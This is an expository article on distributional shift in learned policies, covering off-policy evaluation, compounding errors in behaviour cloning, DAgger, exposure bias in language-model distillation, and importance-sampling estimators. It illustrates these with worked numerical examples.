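# Distributional Shift in Learned Policies: What Logs of Past Behaviour Can and Cannot Say About a New Policy

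## What does a log of past decisions record?

Distributional shift in learned policies is a mismatch between the data people use to build or judge a decision rule and the data the rule produces once it is in use. The problem arises wherever a system records its decisions, such as which products an online shop shows, which treatments a hospital gives, how a robot moves, or which words a language model produces. In each case, the record describes the consequences of one way of deciding, but people want to know the consequences of another.

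Trying a new rule and counting the results is often too dangerous or too expensive. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, rule out letting a partly trained system treat patients, and note that testing a sales chatbot on enough live customers may cost too much. But treatment histories and recorded conversations already exist. Off-policy evaluation means estimating a new rule's performance from such records. Offline reinforcement learning means training the new rule on a fixed record, with no new trials.

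### Policies, rewards and value

A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation. The rule may be random, so that in the same situation it picks one action 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Everything outside the policy (users, patients, machines) is its environment. After each action, the environment returns a number called a reward, which scores the result, and often a new situation that calls for another action. A trajectory is one full sequence of situations, actions and rewards, and its horizon is the number of decisions in it. The value of a policy is the average total reward per trajectory when that policy chooses the actions.

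Off-policy evaluation involves a behaviour policy, which made the decisions in the log, and a target policy, which somebody wants to evaluate or deploy. The behaviour policy need not be software. In medical records, it is how the physicians chose treatments. The propensity of a logged action is the probability with which the behaviour policy chose it, and a well-designed system records it alongside the action.

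The simplest log has a horizon of one. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe it as a list of records, each with a situation, an action and a reward. The log omits the rewards of actions that the behaviour policy did not choose. For example, a recommendation log shows whether a customer bought the product on display, but not whether she would have bought a different one. This is the main difference from the data used to train, say, an image classifier, where each photograph has the right label and any guess can be checked against it.

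### Two messages

Suppose a service sends each user one of two messages at random, A to 90% of users and B to 10%. The reward is 1 if the user responds and 0 if not. Users respond to A 50% of the time and to B 70% of the time. Out of 1,000 users, 900 receive A and 450 of them respond, while 100 receive B and 70 of them respond. The log therefore contains 520 responses in 1,000 records, an average reward of 0.52.

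The log's average of 0.52 is the value of sending B to a tenth of users. A policy that sends B to a share b of users has a value of 0.50 + 0.20 × b, so only b = 0.1 gives 0.52. The value is 0.50 for a policy that always sends A, 0.60 for an even split and 0.70 for a policy that always sends B. Using the log's average as a forecast for the always-B policy would therefore give a value that is 0.18 too low. Collecting a million more records in the same way would not correct this error, because the average would only get closer to 0.52.

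An analyst can still get the right answer in this case by looking only at the 100 users who received B. Of these, 70 were successes, so the analyst correctly concludes that always sending B would have a success rate of about 0.70. This estimate uses only 100 of the 1,000 records, and it assumes that the service picked users at random, which the last part of this section discusses.

### How a change of policy changes the situations

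With one decision per user, a new policy changes the actions and leaves the situations alone. Most applications have longer horizons, and there the action at one step affects the situation at the next. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a trajectory as a product. With s for situations, a for actions and a vertical bar for "given", it is:

p(trajectory) = d(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

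The first factor, d(s₀), is the probability that the trajectory starts in situation s₀. Each π factor is the probability that the policy chooses a given action in the current situation. Each T factor is the probability that the environment moves to a given next situation after that action. Replacing the behaviour policy with the target policy changes only the π factors.

Dividing the target policy's probability of a logged trajectory by the behaviour policy's cancels every d and every T, which is useful because T is usually unknown. The remaining ratio is the importance weight, on which many later methods depend. The same formula also shows that the shift spreads because a different action at the first step leads, through an unchanged T, to different situations at the second.

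*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) works through an example small enough to check by hand. A machine is either good or worn, and at each inspection a crew keeps or replaces it. Keeping a good machine earns 1, and half the time the machine is worn by the next inspection. Keeping a worn machine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing a machine costs 0.5 and always provides a good one. Under the behaviour policy, a cautious crew replaces the machine at nine inspections in ten, whatever its condition. Under the target policy, which is the best for this model, the crew keeps good machines and replaces worn ones.

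In one trajectory, a good machine stays in use, wears out, and then goes to the scrapyard. The probability of this trajectory is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 under the crew and 1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 under the target policy. The middle factor, the chance of wear, is the same in both products, but the target policy produces this trajectory about eleven times as often.

Comparing the policies as a whole requires their occupancy distributions, which show how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Rawat's version discounts later periods, with each period counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Starting from a good machine, the shares of discounted time in his model are as follows.

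| Condition and action | Crew (the log) | Target policy |
|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | 9.5% | 69.0% |
| Good, replace | 85.8% | 0% |
| Worn, keep | 0.5% | 0% |
| Worn, replace | 4.2% | 31.0% |

The crew replaces machines so early that it rarely sees a worn one. Worn machines account for 4.7% of discounted time in the log and 31% under the target policy. In 85.8% of the log, the crew is replacing a good machine, which the target policy never does. Rawat considers this normal. An organisation that chose its old policy for safety will have a log full of the precautions that the new policy is meant to drop.

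Weighted by these shares, the crew loses about 0.35 per period and the target policy earns about 0.53. Suppose an analyst accounts for the change in actions but forgets that the mix of machines will change too. She applies the target policy's actions to the log's mix of 95.3% good machines and 4.7% worn ones, and gets 0.953 × 1 − 0.047 × 0.5, or about 0.93 per period. That is nearly three quarters too high, because the target policy stops replacing machines early and so leaves them worn far more often.

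Policy-induced shift is the difference between two policies' occupancy distributions in the same environment. In the machine example, the log contains every combination that the target policy needs, but other logs may not. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the behaviour policy produced the distribution of logged situations, so a new policy may reach situations about which the data contain no information.

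### Three sources of shift

In the machine example, only the policy's actions change, and machines wear out at the same rate whichever policy is used. In practice, the world may also change, either by itself or because of the policy. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, call these passive and active non-stationarity, and call the combination hybrid. Health care has both kinds. Over decades of patient records, hospitals change for reasons unrelated to any treatment rule, and public health changes in response to the treatments that were available.

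Each source of shift can affect the message service separately, even though the logged 0.70 for B was accurate in each case. If the service sends B to everyone, its overall average rises from 0.52 to 0.70 because the policy acts differently. If a competitor then starts sending similar messages, B's average may drop to 0.60, as it would have under the old policy. If users grow tired of B because they all now receive it, B's average also drops, but the switch caused that drop.

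In a loose sense, the worn machine is also a case of the world reacting to the policy. But the log records the machine's condition, machines always wear by the same rule, and each replacement restarts the process, so the data contain many comparable episodes. When users grow tired of a message, the success rate itself changes, and no column in the log records the cause. The line between the two cases depends partly on the model. Chandak and colleagues point out that one could treat a changing world as one very large fixed environment and its whole history as a single long trajectory. The analyst would then have only one trajectory and no way to collect another.

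Comparing the two policies' probabilities for each logged action corrects only for the first source of shift, not for changes in the reward since the action was logged.

### When a log can answer a question about another policy

The first of three necessary conditions is overlap, which means that the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy may take. Agarwal and Kakade require that wherever the target policy's probability π(a|s) is above zero, the behaviour policy's probability of the same action must be above zero too. They add that if the two policies systematically disagree on some fraction of situations, an error proportional to that fraction is in general unavoidable.

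Suppose the message service never sends B to new users, who make up 5% of the total, and B succeeds 70% of the time with everyone else. Established users then contribute 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 to the value of the always-B policy, and new users contribute between 0 and 0.05, so the value lies between 0.665 and 0.715. An analyst can't narrow that range from the log without assuming that new users resemble established ones.

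Over longer horizons, overlap must hold at every point the target policy reaches. Rawat distinguishes overlap in principle from overlap in practice, which also requires that the probabilities not be too small. The maintenance crew's log has overlap in principle, since the crew keeps one machine in ten and replaces the rest, whichever condition the machines are in. Coverage is how well the data represent what the target policy does. The crew's log has poor coverage because only 4.2% of it concerns the replacement of worn machines.

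The second condition is that no unrecorded cause influences both the action and the outcome. Statisticians call such a cause a confounder. Wang's *Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* gives two examples from commercial systems, promotions launched on the spur of the moment and human operators who overrule the software. The same problem arises in medicine when a physician acts on something she sees at the bedside but does not enter in the chart.

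For example, suppose 10% of users are regular customers, who respond 70% of the time to any message, while all other users respond 50% of the time. Staff overrule the random choice and send B to the regulars and A to everyone else, and nobody records who is a regular. The log shows A going to 90% of users with a 50% success rate, and B going to 10% with a 70% success rate. This log is identical to the earlier one, including the average of 0.52, but now the messages make no difference, and a policy that sends B to everyone would earn 0.52 rather than 0.70.

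No statistical test on those records could distinguish the two worlds, because the records are identical. The analyst has to know how the service assigned the messages. If the service chose at random, using only information in the log, then nothing hidden can connect the message to the user's readiness to respond. Rawat warns that knowing the propensities is not enough to establish this. In the example with the regulars, the software may have recorded a propensity of 0.1 beside every B, but that number would be worthless because the staff made the decision. Wang lists missing propensities among the common failings of real logs, even where the system did choose at random. If the log did show who was a regular, that status would no longer be a hidden confounder, but overlap would fail because no ordinary user ever received B.

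The third condition is an unchanged environment. Agarwal and Kakade describe off-policy evaluation as estimating what would have happened if the target policy had been in use when the log was made. That estimate is also a forecast only if situations and rewards keep arising as they did then. Recent data make this easier to believe but cannot prove it, and the third source of shift (a world that reacts to the new policy) begins only after the old log has ended. A forecast therefore needs some assumption about change. Chandak and colleagues note that if the environment may change in arbitrary ways, it may be impossible to say anything useful about a policy's future performance, even when the policy doesn't contribute to the change. Their method allows the environment to change, provided that the way it changes stays fixed.

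## How do small departures from the training data grow?

The simplest way to use a log is to copy the behaviour policy that produced it, which researchers call the expert in this setting. Behaviour cloning does this by training a new policy to predict the logged action from the logged situation. A good copy rarely disagrees with the expert on the log. In use, though, a single disagreement can take the copy to a situation that the expert never reached, so the log has no example of what to do there.

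### A driver who never strayed

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) described a neural network that steered a test van at Carnegie Mellon University after training on simulated road images. Generating those images took about six hours of computing, so Pomerleau trained a later version to imitate a human driver, as described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The input was a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels, and the correct answer was the direction the person was steering at that moment. Training took about five minutes of driving at about 4 miles per hour.

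The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the training data contained no images taken from a van that had drifted to one side and no examples of returning to the middle. A network trained on this data alone would match the driver well in the middle of the road, but it would not have learned how to steer back once its own small errors had moved the van.

Pomerleau created the missing examples artificially. His software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van were up to 1.25 metres to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off course. For each new image, it computed a steering direction that would bring the van to the point the driver had been heading for. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and for up to half a mile at a time.

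This worked because Pomerleau knew the camera's position, so he could use geometry to calculate both the displaced view and the right correction. Few logs allow this. For example, we can't calculate what a patient's chart would have shown if she had taken a different drug last week, or which treatment her physician would then have chosen.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

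Let T be the horizon. Suppose that in every situation the total variation distance between the copy and the expert is at most e, meaning that the probability of any action or group of actions differs by at most e between the two policies. We can then imagine running both policies with shared randomness, so that in any common situation they choose the same action with probability at least 1 − e. They stay in the same situation as long as their actions agree, so the probability that they are still together after T decisions is at least (1 − e)^T. The probability that they have separated is then at most 1 − (1 − e)^T, which never exceeds e × T. The total variation distance between their trajectories is therefore also at most e × T.

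Suppose each decision incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Once the policies have separated, the copy may lose up to 1 more than the expert at every remaining step, or up to T in total. The probability that they separate is at most e × T, so the copy's expected extra loss is at most e × T².

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved this bound for behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it and cite problems in which the growth is in fact quadratic in the number of steps. The bound requires e to hold only on average over the situations the expert visits, because the copy is always in one of these when it first departs from the expert's behaviour. A low error rate on the log is therefore no evidence of how the copy behaves after its first mistake.

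Suppose a policy copied from an expert errs in 1% of its decisions over a run of 100 steps. If every step from its first mistake onward counts as a failure, the probability of failure at step t is 1 − 0.99^t, and summing over the run gives about 37 expected failures. If the copy instead returns to the expert's path immediately after each mistake, only the mistakes themselves count, and the expected total is 100 × 0.01 = 1. ALVINN processed 25 images a second, so 100 decisions would be four seconds of driving.

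| Error rate e | Horizon T | Expected cost, no recovery | Expected cost, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 114.3 | 2 |

Without recovery, doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the cost at the lower error rate but only triples it at the higher rate, because the cost cannot exceed 1 per step and most trajectories have already gone wrong. Many tasks have costs between those in the last two columns. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell quote a formula by Kääriäinen for a task in which a classifier predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the formula gives about 29 mistakes.

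### Asking the expert about the copy's mistakes

If the log lacks situations the copy will reach, one can run the copy and ask the expert what to do in those situations. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation).

1. The expert performs the task, and the resulting log becomes the first dataset.
2. The developer trains a policy on the dataset.
3. That policy performs the task, and the developer records the situations it reaches.
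4. The expert names the right action for each of those situations, and the developer adds the answers to the dataset.
5. The developer trains a new policy on everything collected so far and returns to step 3.
6. After a set number of rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

The expert can take over some of the decisions in step 3 during the early rounds. Otherwise, a poor first policy may fill the dataset with situations that better policies would never reach.

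The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u × T, at least one of the policies has a total cost no higher than the expert's plus u × T × e, plus a constant. The error rate e is the lowest that any single policy could achieve over all the situations collected. These include situations that earlier policies reached by mistake, so e may be higher than the error rate on the expert's own log. If the expert can undo any mistake in one step, u is 1 and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon T, but if mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound again grows with the square of the horizon. The proof also assumes a strongly convex training loss (roughly, a bowl shape with one lowest point), which deep neural networks generally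 do not have.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A linear controller learned to imitate a human player's steering from about 1,000 images per lap. With plain behaviour cloning, more laps from the human brought no improvement, because the laps were nearly all alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never drove the kart off the track. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which randomly mixes the policies from successive rounds, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

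In their experiment with Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate what would happen next in the game, and it always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned policy sometimes got stuck right against an obstacle, since nothing in the log showed how to get over it from so close. DAgger's policies were trained on those positions and learned to escape. They covered about 3,000 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300.

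The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where a classifier read each word letter by letter. Accuracy was 82% when the classifier treated each letter separately, and 83.6% when it also used the previous letter and was always given the correct one in training. Training it on its own previous guesses with DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%. Only a small part of the classifier's input depended on its earlier guesses, so there was less shift to correct.

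All of this requires an expert who can answer questions about situations he did not choose, and permission to run a half-trained policy. Both are easy to get in a game, but in a hospital, step 3 would mean letting such a policy treat patients, which Levine and colleagues ruled out.

### When a longer horizon does no harm

In the worked example, mistakes fell at random and 63% of trajectories contained at least one. But an error rate of 1% can also come from a copy that is wrong at every step of one trajectory in a hundred and right in all the others. A driving policy that fails only in snow would behave like this if one trip in a hundred were snowy. With 100 steps per trajectory, its expected cost is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, even if it never recovers. The share of trajectories that contain any mistake therefore determines how large the expected cost can be.

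*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) builds a new analysis of behaviour cloning on this observation. It studies training with the log loss, the usual choice in practice. The penalty for each logged action is the natural logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the policy gave that action. An action given a probability of 90% has a penalty of 0.1, and one given 1% has a penalty of 4.6. The sum of these penalties over a trajectory measures how likely the policy was to make all of the expert's choices in turn, so training fits whole trajectories and not just single decisions.

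For an expert who never acts at random, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the copy's value falls short of the expert's by at most

8 × R × log(2 × |Π| / δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a trajectory can earn, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of logged trajectories. The horizon does not appear. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 trajectories, δ = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for finishing the task, the shortfall is at most 0.085, whether the task takes 50 decisions or 500. If every decision can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to the horizon, which is still better than the square.

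The result has conditions, and each of them can fail:

- The candidate policies must include the expert. If even the best candidate disagrees with the expert at some fixed rate per decision, the shortfall can again grow with the horizon.
- One set of parameters must govern all the steps, as in most neural networks. A separate rule for each step means T rules to learn, and the square returns when every decision earns a reward. DAgger does help in this case.
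- The expert must be consistent. If the expert acts partly at random and every decision earns a reward, the number of trajectories needed can grow with T², and Foster and colleagues show that querying the expert does not remove this in general.

The third condition matters for medical logs, where different physicians treat similar patients differently.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with horizons from 50 to 500, scaling the rewards so that the expert's total stayed the same. The copies did not do noticeably worse at longer horizons when controlling a simulated walking figure or playing an Atari game, and in the game they did slightly better. They had the same architecture as the experts, so the policies they could learn included the expert's. A small language model trained to close sequences of brackets in the right order did do worse as the sequences grew. The researchers attribute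 this to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert, and a measure of the expert network's complexity rose with length.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

A steering angle can take any value, so a copy almost never matches the expert's angle exactly. If any mismatch counts as a mistake, nearly all of the copy's decisions are mistakes, even when they are off by only a hundredth of a degree. The guarantees above depend on exact agreement, so they no longer guarantee anything.

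Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, measure error by distance instead. They construct control problems that look easy because the expert is smooth and consistent and the system is stable, meaning that any disturbance dies away quickly, both under the expert and with no control. If the copy is also smooth, has no memory and adds at most a fixed amount of noise, then in some of these problems its error in use over T steps is at least a constant times 1.05^T times the achievable training error. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the copy is. The factor 1.05^T is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

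Small deviations can grow because the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system is the real one. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that copies the demonstrations well is unstable in one of the two systems, where a small deviation grows at every step. The bound holds for any training method, including offline reinforcement learning, where the search for high rewards is a further source of shift.

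Some methods already common in robotics can limit this drift. In action chunking, the policy commits to several actions before observing the situation again. A diffusion policy generates an action by gradually refining random noise, so its randomness can differ from one situation to the next. In simulations of the hard case by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary cloning drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and chunks of four or eight actions did better still. Taking random actions, or none at all, started out worse than the learned policies but ended up better than all of them. Chunking probably helps because the policy cannot react to its own drift within a chunk, which gives a stable system time to damp it.

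Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple cloning also works if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path, which is close to what Pomerleau achieved with shifted images. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies, chunking and wider data collection. If the system itself is unstable, however, no method that has only the expert's log can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

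These results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per decision and let the horizon grow. Foster and colleagues fix the number of logged trajectories and show that good training then limits the share of trajectories with any mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues allow for small errors everywhere, since these are unavoidable with continuous actions, and their bound describes the worst case. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, yet the policies trained to imitate it did not deteriorate over 500 steps. A robot's errors can therefore grow exponentially, but whether they do depends on how the robot responds to errors and whether the demonstrations include any, as well as on the horizon.

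### Language models that continue their own text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the environment only adds the token to the text. During ordinary training, the text so far comes from a person or another model, but in use, more and more of it comes from the model itself.

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) describes this mismatch, known as exposure bias, in distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). In off-policy distillation, the student learns from text the teacher generated, which is behaviour cloning with the teacher as the expert.

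Ordinary language-model training uses the log loss and one network for all positions, as Foster and colleagues' result requires, but two of the result's other conditions may not hold. A small student may be unable to represent the teacher, so the candidate policies may not include the expert. The result also assumes a deterministic expert, whereas the teacher usually picks its tokens partly at random.

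If the student differs from the teacher by at most e per token on average, measured on the teacher's text, then by the side-by-side argument the total variation distance between whole responses is at most e times their length. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) makes the same assumption but concludes that this distance grows with the square of the length, which is too pessimistic. For 1,000 tokens and e = 0.0001, the distance is at most 0.1, while the squared formula gives 100, although the distance can never exceed 1. Growth with the square applies to losses that accumulate after the student has departed from the teacher. In text, such losses may well be small, because many departures are harmless changes of wording.

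*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured the mismatch in a student that handles both images and text. On 1,000 held-out examples with responses of more than 100 tokens, it measured the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities at each position, once after the reference text and once after the student's own text, and kept a running total of each. The gap between the totals widened with length. This confirms that the student matches the teacher less well on its own text, but it is weaker evidence of compounding, because a constant excess per token would also widen the gap. Compounding would require the gap to widen at an increasing rate.

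On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to this problem. The student writes a response to a prompt. At each position in that response, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and the cycle repeats with new responses because the student has changed. Unlike a human driver, the teacher is a program that can grade any number of responses, and a half-trained student's bad responses don't harm anyone during training.

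*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives the usual objective, the reverse KL divergence. It is the average, over responses x that the student writes, of

log(student's probability of x / teacher's probability of x).

The choice between reverse and forward divergence can change which student training favours. Suppose the teacher gives two good answers 49.5% each and a nonsensical one 1%. Student A always gives the first good answer. Student B gives each good answer 30% of the time and nonsense 40% of the time. The reverse divergence, which averages over the student's responses, is about 0.70 for A and 1.18 for B. On-policy training therefore favours A, keeping the student to text to which the teacher assigns high probability but reducing variety. The forward divergence, which averages over the teacher's responses, is about 0.46 for B and infinite for A, because A never gives the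 second good answer. Training on the teacher's text therefore favours B, which covers everything the teacher might write but also produces a lot of nonsense.

On-policy distillation also takes more time and memory. The student has to generate new responses throughout training, and *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* notes that comparing probabilities over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory when responses are long. *DistillLens* (2026), whose experiments include teachers of 1.5 and 6.7 billion parameters, found that on-policy methods scored higher than off-policy ones but usually trained more slowly. Those teachers are small by current standards, so the size of the advantage may differ for the largest models.

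A student's early responses can also be very poor. The teacher is a learned policy too, and garbled text may be as unfamiliar to it as the roadside was to ALVINN, which would make its grades less reliable when the student needs them most. *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* cites a 2025 method by Xu and colleagues that uses the teacher's probabilities to correct such early responses. The paper itself proposes reducing exposure bias without drawing any text from the student during training. *DistillLens* also reports a marked reduction in exposure bias without drawing text from the student, by changing what the student learns from the teacher's fixed text.

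## How can logs from one policy score another?

A new policy's value is easiest to estimate when each record contains a single decision, because the log's only flaw is then that its actions occur in the wrong proportions for the new policy. An analyst can correct the proportions, predict the missing rewards, or combine the two methods.

### Importance sampling

Suppose the message service's log now covers 10,000 users, with the same shares and response rates as before. The 9,000 users who received A gave 4,500 responses, and the 1,000 who received B gave 700. The service's operators want to know the value of a target policy that sends B to 80% of users.

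The target policy chooses B eight times as often as the behaviour policy did, so each B record should count 8 times. It chooses A 20% of the time instead of 90%, so each A record should count 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22 times. The weighted number of responses is 1,000 from A plus 5,600 from B, and dividing by 10,000 gives 0.66. This is correct, because 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.66.

This method is importance sampling, also known as inverse propensity weighting. Let π(a|s) be the target policy's probability of action a in situation s, and β(a|s) the behaviour policy's. Record i has a reward rᵢ and an importance weight wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / β(aᵢ|sᵢ). With n records, the estimate is

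(1/n) × (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ).

*Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average over many possible logs. Let p(s) be the probability of situation s. The pair (s, a) appears in the log with probability p(s) × β(a|s). Multiplying by the weight cancels β and leaves p(s) × π(a|s), which is the probability that the target policy would produce that pair. Multiplying each pair's average reward by this probability and adding up the results gives the target policy's value.

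The cancellation requires overlap. If β(a|s) is zero, the pair (s, a) never appears in the log and no weight can correct for its absence, so importance sampling in effect gives the missing action a reward of zero. In the earlier case, where new users (5% of the total) never receive B, the estimate for the always-B policy averages 0.665, the bottom of the possible range.

### How many records still count

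An unbiased estimate can still be far off in the one log that the analyst has. The variance of the importance sampling estimate is

(1/n) × (the average of w²r² under the behaviour policy − V²),

where V is the target policy's value. Because the weights enter as squares, a few large ones can dominate. For the 80% target, the expression in brackets is 0.9 × 0.22² × 0.5 + 0.1 × 8² × 0.7 − 0.66², or about 4.07. Nearly all of it comes from the B records. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about 0.020.

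The effective sample size measures how much data remains after weighting. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If all weights are equal, it equals the number of records. For the 80% target, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 64,400, so the effective sample size is about 1,550.

| Share of users sent B | Value | Weights of A and B | Effective sample size | Standard error from the log | Standard error from running the policy on 10,000 users |
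|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.54 | 0.89 and 2 | 9,000 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.22 and 8 | 1,550 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0 and 10 | 1,000 | 0.026 | 0.005 |

The same log is therefore almost as good as a live test for the 20% target, and much worse for the other two. The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so an analyst can calculate it without rewards and use it as a warning sign before release. If trajectories contain several decisions, their weights multiply, and the effective sample size can fall much faster.

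Adding data can even make an estimate worse. Agarwal and colleagues construct an example with one record from each of two behaviour policies, one similar to the target policy and one very different. Using both records gives a variance of 64.27, while dropping the one from the dissimilar policy reduces it to 4.27. A better solution is to keep both and weight each in inverse proportion to its variance. The noisier record, from the dissimilar policy, then gets less than 2% of the weight, and the variance falls slightly further, to about 4.20. This matters to companies that update their policies often and want to pool the logs.

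### Dividing by the total weight

Part of the error in importance sampling comes from chance variation in how many users receive each action. Suppose 1,030 users happen to get B instead of 1,000, and 70% of them respond as before. For the always-B policy, each of these records has a weight of 10, so the estimate is 10 × 721 / 10,000 = 0.721. If all 1,030 had responded, the estimate would have been 1.03, although no policy can have a value above 1.

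The self-normalised estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records:

(w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

With 1,030 B users, this gives 7,210 / 10,300 = 0.70. The result always lies between the lowest and highest logged rewards. It has a small bias, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages, but the bias disappears as the log grows. Its variance is approximately (1/n) times the average of w²(r − V)², so it depends on how far rewards lie from V rather than from zero. The standard error falls from 0.020 to 0.012 for the 80% target, and from 0.026 to 0.014 for the always-B policy.

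Self-normalisation also removes any error that multiplies all the propensities by the same factor, but it does not correct for missing overlap. If new users never receive B, the self-normalised estimate for the always-B policy is about 0.70, which is correct only if new users would respond to B as established users do. The missing overlap shows in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.95 here because the records of new users all have a weight of zero.

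### Predicting rewards

The direct method fits a model to the log that predicts the average reward of any action in any situation. Call this prediction q(s,a). The estimate is the average, over all logged situations, of

the sum over actions of π(a|s) × q(s,a).

This calculation uses no propensities, so errors in them don't affect it, and without large weights its variance is usually low. But it can be biased if the model is wrong about actions that the target policy favours, and a larger log of the same kind may not reduce that bias. Saito, Aihara and colleagues (2021), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, point out that it is hard to determine from the data how wrong the model is. Where overlap fails, the calculation can still produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating.

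Suppose a model predicts A's response rate correctly but predicts 60% for B when the true rate is 70%, perhaps because nine tenths of its training records were about A. For the 80% target it predicts 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.58, which is 0.08 too low.

The doubly robust estimator starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct its errors. It averages the following over the records:

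(the sum over actions of π(a|sᵢ) × q(sᵢ,a)) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − q(sᵢ,aᵢ)).

In the example, B users' response rate is 0.10 higher than the model predicts. They make up a tenth of the log and have a weight of 8, so the correction is 0.1 × 8 × 0.10 = 0.08, which brings the estimate back to 0.66.

The method has this name because its estimate is accurate in large samples if either the model or the propensities are right. The next table shows the average estimates for the 80% target, whose true value is 0.66. The wrong model is the one above. The wrong propensities are 0.2 for B and 0.8 for A, while the system actually used 0.1 and 0.9.

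| Estimator | Both right | Model wrong | Propensities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Self-normalised | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Direct method | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Doubly robust | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

When the model and the recorded propensity are both wrong, their errors multiply. The model is off by 0.10 for an action that the target policy takes 80% of the time, and the recorded propensity halves the correction, so the estimate is 0.04 too low. Two moderate errors can therefore cause a smaller error in the estimate than one causes in the simpler methods, but the estimate may still be poor. None of the four estimators removes the effect of a hidden confounder.

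A good model also reduces variance, because the large weights then multiply prediction errors, which are usually smaller than the rewards. The standard error for the 80% target is about 0.012, even with the wrong model for B. That is no better than the self-normalised estimator, but this example has only two actions and no information about users. The advantage is greater when the situation predicts the reward well. Saito and colleagues note that with a poor model, the doubly robust estimate can be less accurate than plain importance sampling.

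### A test on a fashion site

To find out how accurate these methods are in practice, someone has to run the target policy as well. Saito and colleagues did this on ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site, for seven days in November 2019. Each time the site showed recommendations, it chose at random between a policy that picked items uniformly at random and one that used Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible click rate for each item based on past clicks and shows the items with the highest draws. The resulting Open Bandit Dataset has about 26 million records from three campaigns and includes the propensity of every displayed item.

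The researchers used the Thompson sampling log to estimate the random policy's click rate, then compared the estimate with the clicks that policy actually received. They repeated this on 200 resampled versions of the log. In the campaign that covered all items, the real click rate was 0.35% for the random policy and 0.50% for Thompson sampling. The typical errors (root mean squared errors) in that campaign, in percentage points, were as follows.

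| Estimator | 10,000 records | 300,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 0.190 | 0.049 |
| Self-normalised | 0.164 | 0.051 |
| Direct method | 0.080 | 0.103 |
| Doubly robust | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| Doubly robust with shrinkage | 0.077 | 0.032 |

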